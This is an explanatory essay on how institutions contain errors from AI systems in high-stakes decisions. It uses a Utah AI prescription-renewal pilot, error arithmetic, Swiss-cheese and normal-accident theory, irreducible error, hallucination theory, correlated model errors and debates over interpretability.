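# Governing high-stakes AI mistakes: how institutions limit the harm from errors they cannot prevent or fully explain

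## What does it mean to contain an AI mistake?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in decisions about medical treatment, welfare benefits, credit and transport. Some of these decisions are wrong, and often nobody can say why the system produced them. Institutions govern high-stakes AI mistakes through rules and working practices for deciding how much error to accept, looking for errors and limiting the damage. A *high-stakes decision* is one where an error can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or livelihood, or damage that is hard to reverse. *Containment* covers everything that keeps an error from becoming harm, or keeps the harm small: checks, limits, early detection, stopping and repair. Most of these ideas predate AI and come from medicine, aviation, nuclear power and other fields where people have long had to work safely alongside fallible colleagues and machines.

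### A prescription that should have ended

Suppose a 70-year-old woman takes chlorthalidone, a diuretic, for high blood pressure. A hospital doctor finds that her blood sodium has fallen too low, suspects the drug and stops it, but nobody tells the pharmacy. Three weeks later, she asks an AI system on her phone to renew her usual medicines. The system finds an active prescription for chlorthalidone in her dispensing record and renews it for 90 days. She takes the pills, becomes dizzy and confused, and falls.

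The woman is invented, but the setting is real. Utah has let a company named Doctronic test AI renewal of existing prescriptions since January 2026. About three months into the test, the state's status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentioned no report of a serious safety incident. The gap in the record is also real. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) warns that a doctor may have stopped a drug at a recent visit while the dispensing data still show the old prescription as active.

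The earliest chance to prevent the fall came at the hospital, before the AI system played any part. American clinics can send pharmacies an automatic cancellation message, CancelRx, when a doctor stops a drug. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) followed a Wisconsin health system for a year before and a year after it introduced CancelRx. Among drugs that are not controlled substances, which include chlorthalidone, the share of stopped prescriptions that the pharmacy also cancelled rose by 59 percentage points, from about 30%. That is a large effect for one added safeguard, but the study measured cancellations in the pharmacy's records and did not count injuries.

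The company could also have limited what its system may do. It could have kept diuretics off the list of eligible drugs, or required a recent blood test, as the Utah office proposed for chlorthalidone. A 30-day renewal would have left fewer pills in the house than a 90-day one. The system could have asked the woman whether any doctor had changed her medicines and, if she said yes, passed the case to a physician, a step called *escalation*. A physician or the pharmacist could have checked the renewal before it went out. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefit company, Utah's scheme labels AI renewals for pharmacists, who may send any of them to a physician.

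Once she has swallowed the pills, only alarms and remedies can limit the harm. For an alarm to work, somebody has to notice the fall, connect it to the renewal, look for other patients in the same position and suspend the system if there are many. The same office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report any adverse outcome of a renewal that it learns of. The company may not find out, however, because an emergency department that treats a confused patient has no obvious reason to call the maker of an app. For the remedy, somebody has to treat her, correct the record so that the drug is not renewed again next quarter, and pay for the injury.

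Doctors and pharmacists made this mistake long before AI. *CancelRx case study* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2023) cites research from 2003 in which pharmacies went on to dispense 5% of the drugs that clinics had stopped. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wants the state to suspend the pilot, argues that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The policy office replies that in ordinary practice a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue with little individual review. Both can be right, since the board is describing what a renewal should involve and the office is describing what often happens. An AI system that copies the common practice can repeat its errors much faster than a clinician working through a queue.

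### Error, incident and harm

An *error* is an output that is wrong for the case at hand. The renewal was an error, even though it agreed with the record the system consulted, because the woman should no longer have been taking the drug. *Harm* is the injury or loss a person suffers, in her case the fall and its consequences. An *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm or could have done so. If the pharmacist had noticed something odd and phoned the hospital, there would have been an error and an incident but no harm. Harm can also occur without error, as when a correctly renewed drug has a rare side effect.

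These distinctions affect what an institution can learn. If it records only harm, it learns about stale prescriptions after one has injured a patient, whereas if it records incidents, it may learn about them when a pharmacist calls. In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason argued to doctors that without detailed study of near misses, an organisation cannot find the traps its staff keep falling into. He also divided the management of error into two tasks, making dangerous errors rarer and building systems that tolerate the errors that still occur. Containment mostly involves the second task.

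### Three sources of opacity

After an error, people want to know how the system arrived at it, but they may not be able to find out. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons. A company or a state may keep the workings secret, to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. The workings may be open to inspection, but written in code that the people who need to understand them cannot read. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow. A machine-learning model computes its output from a very large number of numerical settings adjusted during training, and these do not correspond to steps of reasoning that a person could check one by one.

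A law or a contract can end secrecy, if necessary by giving a few auditors confidential access. An agency that lacks expertise can hire experts. Neither step does much about complexity, because an expert who can see every number in the model may still be unable to say why it approved one renewal and refused another. In the strict sense, then, an *opaque system* is one where nobody, even with full access, can explain how it gets from input to output in a form that people can check. A system described as opaque may only be secret, which is worth checking.

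A fully legible program with the rule "renew whatever the record lists as active" would have made the same mistake, so opacity did not cause the fall. But opacity makes it harder to find out who else is in danger. An investigator can tell from a legible rule that it is every patient whose doctor stopped a drug without telling the pharmacy, whereas with an opaque system she has to search the outputs for a pattern and can't be sure she has found the right one.

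Opacity also makes it harder to know where to put checks. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that society built its safeguards around human weaknesses. People err at the edge of their knowledge, err more when they are tired, and often know when they are out of their depth, so a supervisor has some idea where to look. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models err at scattered points and with undiminished confidence. Their essay offers examples rather than measurements, and they concede that some of these oddities have human counterparts. Models have also changed a good deal since January 2025, and their pattern of errors may well have changed too. Even so, checks that worked on people still need to be tested on models.

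### Counting the errors that get through

The damage from a flaw depends heavily on how often the system repeats the mistake before somebody stops it. A simple product gives the scale:

**uncaught errors = decisions per day × error rate × share of errors that pass the checks × days until stopped**

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 errors. Checks catch 80 of these, so 20 get through each day. If the system runs for 30 days before anyone stops it, 600 uncaught errors accumulate. If the institution notices the problem and stops the system after 3 days, the total is 60, even though the system is no more accurate. Reducing each factor, such as the error rate, the share of errors that get through or the time before the system is stopped, takes a different type of measure.

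| Factor | Illustrative value | Measures that lower it | In the renewal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 10,000 | Limits on tasks, users and volume | A short list of eligible drugs |
| Error rate | 1% | Testing before use, better data, refusal to decide unsure cases | Access to the hospital's records |
| Share that passes the checks | 20% | Human review, automatic cross-checks | A physician's or pharmacist's check |
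| Days until stopped | 30 | Monitoring, incident reports, authority to switch off | A complaint line, power to suspend renewals |

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in any of them has the same effect. Cutting the volume to 1,000 decisions a day also gives 60, and so do checks that let only 2% of errors through. An institution that cannot make an opaque model more accurate can still work on the other three factors. Clinical laboratories use a more elaborate version of this calculation to plan their quality control. They estimate how many unreliable results they will release after an analyser drifts and before a control test reveals it.

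The calculation holds only if changing one factor leaves the others unchanged. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes failures that gradually make people and procedures worse at catching errors. For example, a long run of satisfactory answers leads users to rely on a system more than its record warrants. Suppose that developers halve the error rate to 0.5%, but reviewers, reassured, now miss half of the errors instead of a fifth. Over 30 days, 750 errors would get through, more than before the improvement. The paper is a perspective and does not estimate how common such failures are, so the size of the effect is an open question, but an institution that improves its model has reason to measure again how many errors its checks miss.

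The formula also counts all errors equally, however much harm they do. If one in 10,000 wrong renewals of a skin cream sends a patient to hospital, 600 of them would lead to an expected 0.06 admissions. If one in 20 wrong renewals of a blood thinner does, 60 of them would lead to an expected 3 admissions, fifty times as many from a tenth of the errors. Severity therefore needs to be accounted for, preferably with a separate calculation for each grade of harm, because the checks may not work equally well on all of them. A reviewer who catches every absurd dose but misses every plausible wrong dose can have a good average catch rate and still let the dangerous cases through.

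### Layers that fail together

The share of errors that gets through usually depends on several checks in a row, and Reason gave the best-known account of how they combine. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no damage. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all.

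Reason traced the holes to two causes. *Active failures* are slips, mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the plant, and their effects are usually brief. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses left in the system by earlier decisions of designers, managers and procedure writers, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. In the renewal case, the hospital's failure to tell the pharmacy was an active failure, and a dispensing record that did not reliably register a doctor's decision to stop a drug was a latent condition. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues sort such failures into four levels: unsafe acts, their preconditions, supervision and the organisation. Institutions should look at the levels above the person who slipped, because they can find and repair latent conditions before an accident but can seldom foresee the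 particular slip.

Much of the reassurance in this picture comes from multiplying the checks' miss rates. If each of three checks independently misses 10% of errors, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same errors, one in 10 does, a hundred times as many. The renewal is worryingly close to the second case. The AI system, the reviewing physician and the pharmacist may all consult the same dispensing record, where all three will find an active prescription. A fourth reviewer using that record would add almost no protection, but a blood test or a call to the hospital would add a great deal because it draws on different information. Errors that coincide more often than chance predicts are called *correlated errors*, and they can also arise across institutions when many of them use the same model.

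### Are accidents normal?

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) recounts the debates among safety researchers in which Reason's model took shape over about ten years. One participant, the sociologist Charles Perrow, was much less hopeful about adding layers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Perrow argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people run them. Such systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody can pause, improvise or substitute. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, and did not claim that they are frequent. Extra safety devices may even make matters worse, since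 each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

CancelRx is a small example of the worry. Watterson and colleagues interviewed 24 medical assistants, pharmacists and pharmacy administrators and found that the automatic message streamlined cancellations but also increased the pharmacists' workload and introduced new errors. Some medical assistants trusted the message and stopped calling pharmacies about it, while others kept calling about everything. The jump in cancelled prescriptions still suggests that the safeguard was worth having.

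Perrow also argued that complexity and tight coupling require conflicting kinds of control. Complex systems need discretion on the spot, because only the people there can see the surprise, while tightly coupled systems need central command, because there is no time to improvise. Perrow thought no organisation could provide both. Researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan replied with studies of US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. They called these *high-reliability organisations* because they had fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. In Reason's summary of this work, these organisations alternate between the two kinds of control. They run by hierarchy in routine operation, shift control to the experts on the spot in an emergency, and return to hierarchy afterwards. Their staff expect to make errors,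 rehearse failures, and treat a single failure as a sign of a general weakness.

This is good evidence that organisation matters, and weaker evidence against Perrow. The researchers chose organisations for their near absence of catastrophes "over several years", but an organisation that averages one catastrophe every fifty years still has about an 82% chance of getting through any given decade without one. Perrow's position, however, is hard to disprove, because a defender can attribute any clean record to luck.

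For AI, the two sides recommend different investments. High reliability depends on people who know their equipment well enough to improvise when it goes wrong, and with an opaque system they lack part of that knowledge. That is a reason to favour Perrow's remedy of loosening the coupling, by delaying the effects of decisions, limiting the quantities involved and making decisions reversible. Prescription renewal allows for this, since time passes before the pharmacist hands over the pills and weeks more before the patient has taken them all. An automatic brake in a car allows no such delay, so far more of its safety has to come from testing beforehand.

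### Who can act

No single party controls all four factors. The developer builds and tests the system, has the most influence on its error rate, and can change it for every user at once. The deploying institution, such as a hospital, bank or public agency, chooses which tasks the system does and how many, provides staff to carry out checks, and can switch the system off. The professional sees the individual case and may have information about it that the system lacks. A regulator authorises products, sets conditions on their use, gathers reports from many institutions, and can stop a product from being used anywhere. An insurer prices the risk or declines to cover it. Courts act after the harm, but their rulings on who pays affect how carefully everyone else behaves beforehand.

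In practice, the roles overlap or go unfilled. Doctronic is both developer and deployer. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after the system was live. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law professor Michelle Mello said that courts had not yet decided whether the company bears the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody had asked them to rule on it. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

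The affected person is often the first to notice that something is wrong and the least able to tell that a machine was involved. The Utah agreement therefore requires the company to tell each user, before continuing with the renewal, that they are dealing with an AI system and where they can complain.

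## Why can the errors not be eliminated?

Some of an AI system's errors come from poor data or poor design, and its developers can remove those. Others remain however good the model is, because the information it receives does not settle the answer. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records, with the same symptoms, the same age and the same blood results, and that 70 of them have disease A and 30 have disease B. A system that has to answer every case can do no better than to answer A each time, and it will be wrong for 30 patients. Mixing the answers makes matters worse. If it answers A for a random 70% of the patients and B for the rest, it will be wrong for about 42 of them (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42). *Irreducible error* is the error that remains for the best possible predictor, because identical inputs can have different correct answers. Across a whole population of cases:

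**irreducible error = 1 − average probability of the likeliest answer**

A million more records of the same kind would only make the 70% estimate more precise, but a new test can reduce the number of errors. Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B. Then 7 of the 70 patients with A will test negative, and 3 of the 30 with B will test positive. A system that answers A after a positive test and B after a negative one will therefore be wrong for 10 patients instead of 30.

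So error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. In the renewal example, no model could detect from the dispensing record alone that a doctor had stopped the drug, but the hospital's notes would show it. Institutions cannot obtain other information, such as whether a patient will catch pneumonia next month, because it does not exist yet when someone has to decide.

### Half a million students

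Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, applied this reasoning to medicine in *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (The Conversation, December 2025). Diseases share symptoms, and people with the same disease can have different symptoms, so medical datasets overlap in ways that rule out error-free AI. His main evidence comes from education. He and his students tried to predict who would finish their degree on time, using data on more than half a million people who attended the National Autonomous University of Mexico between 2008 and 2020. They tested several popular algorithms and wrote one of their own. The best were right about 80% of the time. Many students had the same grades, age, gender, socioeconomic status and other recorded features, but only some of them finished on time.

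Those matching students show that some of the error is irreducible with these records, but not that the entire 20% is. Finding the minimum error would require grouping students with identical records and counting the less common outcome in each group. The article also omits the share of students who finished on time, which makes the 80% accuracy hard to judge. If 70% finished late, predicting lateness for everyone would already be 70% accurate. Gershenson has a stronger case that data on more students would help little, and that a pregnancy, a death in the family or the loss of a job may come after the first year, when the university has already made its prediction.

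He co-authored the paper that sets out the general theory, *The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, *EPJ Data Science*, July 2025). The paper does not use the student data and begins with an artificial problem that has a single measurement, x, between 0 and 1. At x = 0.9, nine cases in ten belong to one class; at x = 0.5, the classes are equally likely; at x = 0.1, nine in ten belong to the other. The best rule picks the likelier class at every point and is right 75% of the time on average. When the team trained models on this problem, a large neural network did worse than a small one, even with plenty of data.

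Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real dataset, so the team estimates them. In effect, the method finds the cases most similar to each case, calculates the share that belongs to their most common class, and averages these shares over the dataset. For the 100 patients with identical records, it would give about 70%. On most of the public datasets the team tried, this estimate was close to the accuracy of the best of four standard models.

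On several datasets, however, the models beat the estimated limit, so the estimates cannot have been exact. One of these datasets grades cars on six attributes by a fixed rule that a very small decision tree can learn, so perfect accuracy is possible. The estimated limit was well below that because the dataset has too few cars for each combination of attributes, and the method had to count neighbours with different grades. Irreducible error is real but hard to measure, so a hospital should be sceptical of a vendor who blames a mediocre result on the limits of the data.

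A rougher check is to compare different algorithms. In *Classification at the Accuracy Limit (2022)*, three classifiers that work on very different principles all reached the same theoretical ceiling on two overlapping clouds of artificial data. DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, suggests changing the algorithm and also adding measurements to see whether accuracy improves. If a new algorithm lifts accuracy from 60% to 65%, and a new measurement lifts it to 70%, the ceiling is probably higher still. If every algorithm stops improving at the same accuracy, the money is better spent on a new measurement than on a bigger model.

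### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model composes an answer instead of choosing between two diagnoses, but its errors have a related statistical source. The best-known account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper, three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, uses *hallucination* to mean a plausible falsehood. In one example, from May 2025, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

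Developers first train a language model to match the distribution of text in a very large collection, a stage called *pretraining* that yields a *base model*. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will produce some errors even if every statement in the collection is true. Their proof compares writing with the simpler task of telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn from the training distribution, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The base model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of possible falsehoods), and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then links the two tasks:

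**rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − two corrections**

The factor of two arises because falsehoods make up only half of the test. If the model accepts 10% of all possible falsehoods, those mistakes amount to 5% of the test. But each accepted falsehood has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. The two corrections are the ratio of valid statements to false ones and a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps the calibration error small, and for a fact such as a birthday the ratio is small too, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

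Birthdays are hard for a language model to predict because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to a new word, but it cannot use other people's birthdays to work out the birthday of someone who is not in its training text. The number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample gives a good estimate of how many are missing from it. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

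A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats passages from an error-free collection. The theorem does not rule out such models, but they match the distribution of language poorly, and matching it is the goal of pretraining.

Developers continue to train a model after this stage, often to reduce falsehoods, so the survival of confident falsehoods needs a separate explanation. Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Most of the tests on which developers compete give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of getting a date right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring, because a few extra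 tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing. Unlike the theorem, this is an argument about incentives, and its strength depends on how much developers train their models to do well on such tests.

### What the theorems leave open

The paper's lower bound applies to base models, whereas the products that hospitals and agencies use have had further training, can often search for information, and can decline to answer. A library guide at Illinois Tech therefore overstates the result when it cites the paper to support the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Still, a system that declined to answer for all 100 patients in the opening example would make no errors but would help nobody. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work with a similar trade-off, in which a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements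 or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Whether hallucination is inevitable also depends on how it is defined. *Innovation* (2026) sets out the framework of an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a model hallucinates if it gives any positive probability to a statement outside the distribution of its training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it produced a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks, and a model that did so once in a billion answers would count just as much as one that did so in every third. Such a result is valid mathematics, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate an error rate. The birthday bound gives a rate, but only for base models and for facts without a pattern. Much of what a prescriber needs to know, such as how kidney disease affects the safe dose of a drug, appears many times in the medical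 literature and follows patterns.

Developers have reduced errors through further training. Kalai and colleagues list several kinds, some based on human feedback, that cut down falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But in one line of research they describe, training a model on new facts first lowered its rate of hallucination and later raised it. They wrote in September 2025 that the newest models still hallucinated, though models have advanced considerably since then. To know a current model's error rate at renewing prescriptions or assessing benefit claims, somebody has to measure it on that task, with the data the system will actually receive.

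### How the errors differ from human ones

An AI system with the same error rate as a doctor can still be harder to work with, because it makes different kinds of mistakes. Schneier and Sanders give examples of safeguards against mistakes that people can foresee. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes after long hours at one task, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. But a language model, they say, might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

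The theory of Kalai and colleagues suggests that errors should be most common for facts that the training text rarely mentions and that follow no pattern. But the user of a medical chatbot doesn't know how often a given fact appeared in the training text, so the errors are unpredictable to her.

The tone of an answer doesn't help her much either. Hiltzik (2026) recounts in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* how the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of his Apple Watch data. The chatbot returned such a dire warning about his heart that he went to his cardiologist, who found him in excellent health. Another cardiologist, Eric Topol, reviewed the data and called the warning "baseless". This is a single case, and it was fortunate in one respect, because a false alarm sends the patient to somebody who can correct it. A sick man wrongly told that his heart was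 fine would have had no reason to see anyone.

An AI system that sounds confident may still show signs of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity carried information about whether its answer was correct. They also cite research that detects falsehoods by asking a model related questions and comparing the answers. If the model gives three different birthdays for the same man, for example, that is a clear warning. Comparing answers doesn't work when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

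For institutions, the most important difference between human and AI errors is probably that an AI system can repeat the same error everywhere it is used. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year across a country have an unusual form of some disease, and that doctors, erring independently, misread it 5% of the time. About 50 patients receive a wrong diagnosis. If all the hospitals instead use one AI system that is also wrong in 5% of all its cases, but whose errors include every case of this unusual form, all 1,000 patients receive a wrong diagnosis, though the system's average accuracy is no worse than the doctors'. Using one system also makes repair easier, since a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, whereas retraining a profession would take years. Copies do not always behave identically, as the three birthdays show, but they all share the model's weaknesses.

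### When models err together

An institution can try to catch one model's mistakes with another model, but this works well only if the two fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time if they picked among the three wrong answers at random. Agreement on a wrong answer is the dangerous outcome for a cross-check, because when the models give different wrong answers, the disagreement can alert somebody.

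The paper found that the models' errors were correlated, and more strongly when the models shared a developer or base architecture. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models. If that pattern holds, a second model adds less protection as models improve. However, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may converge on the closer ones. The measure treats all wrong answers alike, so it cannot distinguish a harmless near miss from a serious shared blind spot.

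If two models each get 5% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.25% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many. Buying the second model from a different developer is a sensible start, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors will be independent. An institution that buys a second model as a safeguard should therefore test both on the same cases and count the joint failures.

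When institutions' errors are correlated, the same person is also more likely to be wronged by all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives hiring as an example. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If they err independently, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one model that gives the same application the same score, the chance is one in ten. Real employers fall between these extremes, since human recruiters share prejudices too. Answers to multiple-choice questions cannot show how close a given industry comes to the second extreme, because that depends on how many firms use the same model and how much weight they give to its output.

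### Does unavoidable error make human supervision necessary?

Gershenson ends his article by arguing that it is too early for AI to prescribe drugs without human oversight. He adds that mistakes may be built into the technology, which "could mean" that human supervision "will always be necessary" where health is at stake. The summary printed above the article has no such hedge: if AI can't tell apart illnesses with the same symptoms, it "won't be able to operate accurately without human oversight".

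The conclusion does not follow from irreducible error alone, because the limit on accuracy applies to any predictor that sees the same inputs. A doctor who sees only the record of the 100 patients will also be wrong at least 30% of the time. Franco and colleagues describe the inability to raise accuracy past a boundary as a limitation of "artificial (or natural) intelligence". Gershenson accepts that humans err. The toll of human error is large, although there is no agreed figure for it. Glazier and Ko explain in *Ask the doctors* that an often-quoted estimate of 200,000 American deaths a year from medical error includes failures such as poor coordination and lack of access to care.

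Unavoidable errors make supervision necessary only if supervision reduces harm. A supervisor can reduce harm if she has information the system lacks, because she can examine the patient or order a test that distinguishes between two possible diagnoses. She can also catch errors that a better model would not have made. However, she may overrule the system when it is right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer corrects half of those but also overturns 6% of the 900 correct ones. She removes 50 errors and adds 54. At the same rates, she would remove 150 errors and add 42 if 300 outputs were wrong, but remove 5 and add about 59 if only 10 were wrong. These calculations treat all errors as equal, and a reviewer who stops the fatal ones may be worth having even if she adds several trivial ones.

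The word "always" is thus the weakest part of the claim, because a reviewer who helps today may do net harm once the system improves. Gershenson offers a version of the missing premise, that teams of humans and machines tend to do better than either alone, but he gives no figures for it. Naked Capitalism, a blog that reprinted the article, objected in its preface that a doctor who reviews AI recommendations may be "the worst of all possible worlds", since doctors who rely on such help can lose their own skill. Whether reviewers reduce harm has to be measured, and the answer may differ from task to task. Caution is easier to defend for the present. Until somebody has measured how a prescribing system errs, a physician's check is a reasonable precaution, provided that she has information that the system lacked.

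## Must an institution understand how the system reasons?

A hospital can count how often a system is wrong without knowing how it reaches its answers. Writers on medical AI disagree about whether that is enough. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus and no movement towards one. Some writers would rely on *validation*, which means testing a system on the kind of case it will face. Others want to know how it reached an answer. They can ask for an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, or they can keep an opaque model and have another program produce a *post hoc explanation* afterwards. Calls for "explainable AI" often fail to distinguish the two, although the evidence for them is very different.

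### Medicine's own black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for validation in 2019, pointing out that medicine already depends on treatments nobody fully understands. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes his conclusion, repeats two of his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors were right to use both, because patients improved. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on theories they were confident in. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed they were mistaken.

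London adds that a clinician's judgement also comes from a neural network, her brain, which nobody can inspect either. She can give reasons, but people often construct their reasons after the fact. Rejecting an accurate system because it is opaque can also harm patients. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 90, with equally many false alarms. A hospital that insists on the readable system misses five more cancers in every hundred.

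London wants regulators to approve each system only for the tasks on which it has been tested, compare it with usual care in trials, and audit it again as practice changes. Blackman and Veerapen quote some critics who object that accuracy does not guarantee better health, because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement. That is true, but a trial that follows real patients would also capture this response.

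### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug's composition stays the same after approval, so its trial results still apply years later, whereas developers can change software after it has been tested. Drug trials also assign patients to treatment at random, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the drug. Few AI products had been through randomized trials when Babic, Gerke and colleagues wrote *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a product already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The example of lithium therefore supports opaque systems that have been through comparable trials, which excluded most of the systems on sale at the time.

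Software can also fail when it is used in a new setting. One critic in the review by Blackman and Veerapen describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that open development practices would expose them. A clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data, much as she would with participants in a drug trial. They also note that a system can be wrong even when its explanation looks sensible.

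Knowing a mechanism does help people decide what to test. Doctors know that chlorthalidone makes the kidneys excrete sodium, so they know to check a patient's sodium. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that researchers built to predict deaths in intensive care from a large hospital database. A closer look revealed that the model treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. Testing it on more patients from the same hospital would probably not have exposed the problem, because priests visited the dying there too. But the model would go wrong in a hospital with different visiting habits. Researchers who know that it relies on priests' visits can see that they should test it elsewhere next.

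A neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using that ranking to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Many people take this as proof that doctors must be able to understand how a model makes its predictions. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would be using those predictions to answer a different question. He proposes testing the model for the decision the hospital intends to make. That would work if someone thinks to include asthmatic patients who do not receive intensive care, and it is much easier to think of them when the model can be understood.

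### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the assumption behind the argument so far, that a hospital must give up accuracy to get a readable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls this a myth and argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or past offences. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about where they came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

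Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The length of the questionnaire also makes errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. A judge is supposed to take that into account herself, but she may not realise that it is missing, and she cannot tell how far to adjust the score without knowing what went into it. With a readable model, she could see what was left out.

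Rudin thinks that institutions keep buying opaque models partly because vendors can charge for them, whereas nobody would pay per prediction for three rules that fit on a card. Her argument is strongest for records with a few dozen meaningful columns. She believes that developers can build some interpretability into image analysis as well, but Babic and colleagues expect a real loss of accuracy there and in genetics, because each case has so many inputs. Reading a hospital letter also takes more than a short list of rules. A renewal service could use a language model to find the relevant sentence and leave the decision to written rules, so that only the reading step is opaque. Before buying an opaque system, an institution can ask the vendor how much better it does than the best simple model on the same data. If the difference is negligible, the institution has little reason to accept the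 opacity.

### Explanations added afterwards

A common kind of post hoc explanation comes from a second, simpler model trained to reproduce the original model's outputs. Rudin points out that the second model cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, the institution would not need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

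Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models work in the same way. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in American data. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions from race alone, which would suggest that a defendant was rated high-risk because he is black, though the original model never used race. She believes that the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. ProPublica's linear approximation of COMPAS depended on race, but COMPAS itself may not.

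For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Such a map can reveal that a system is relying on the wrong part of an X-ray, but it doesn't show how the system uses the right part to reach its output.

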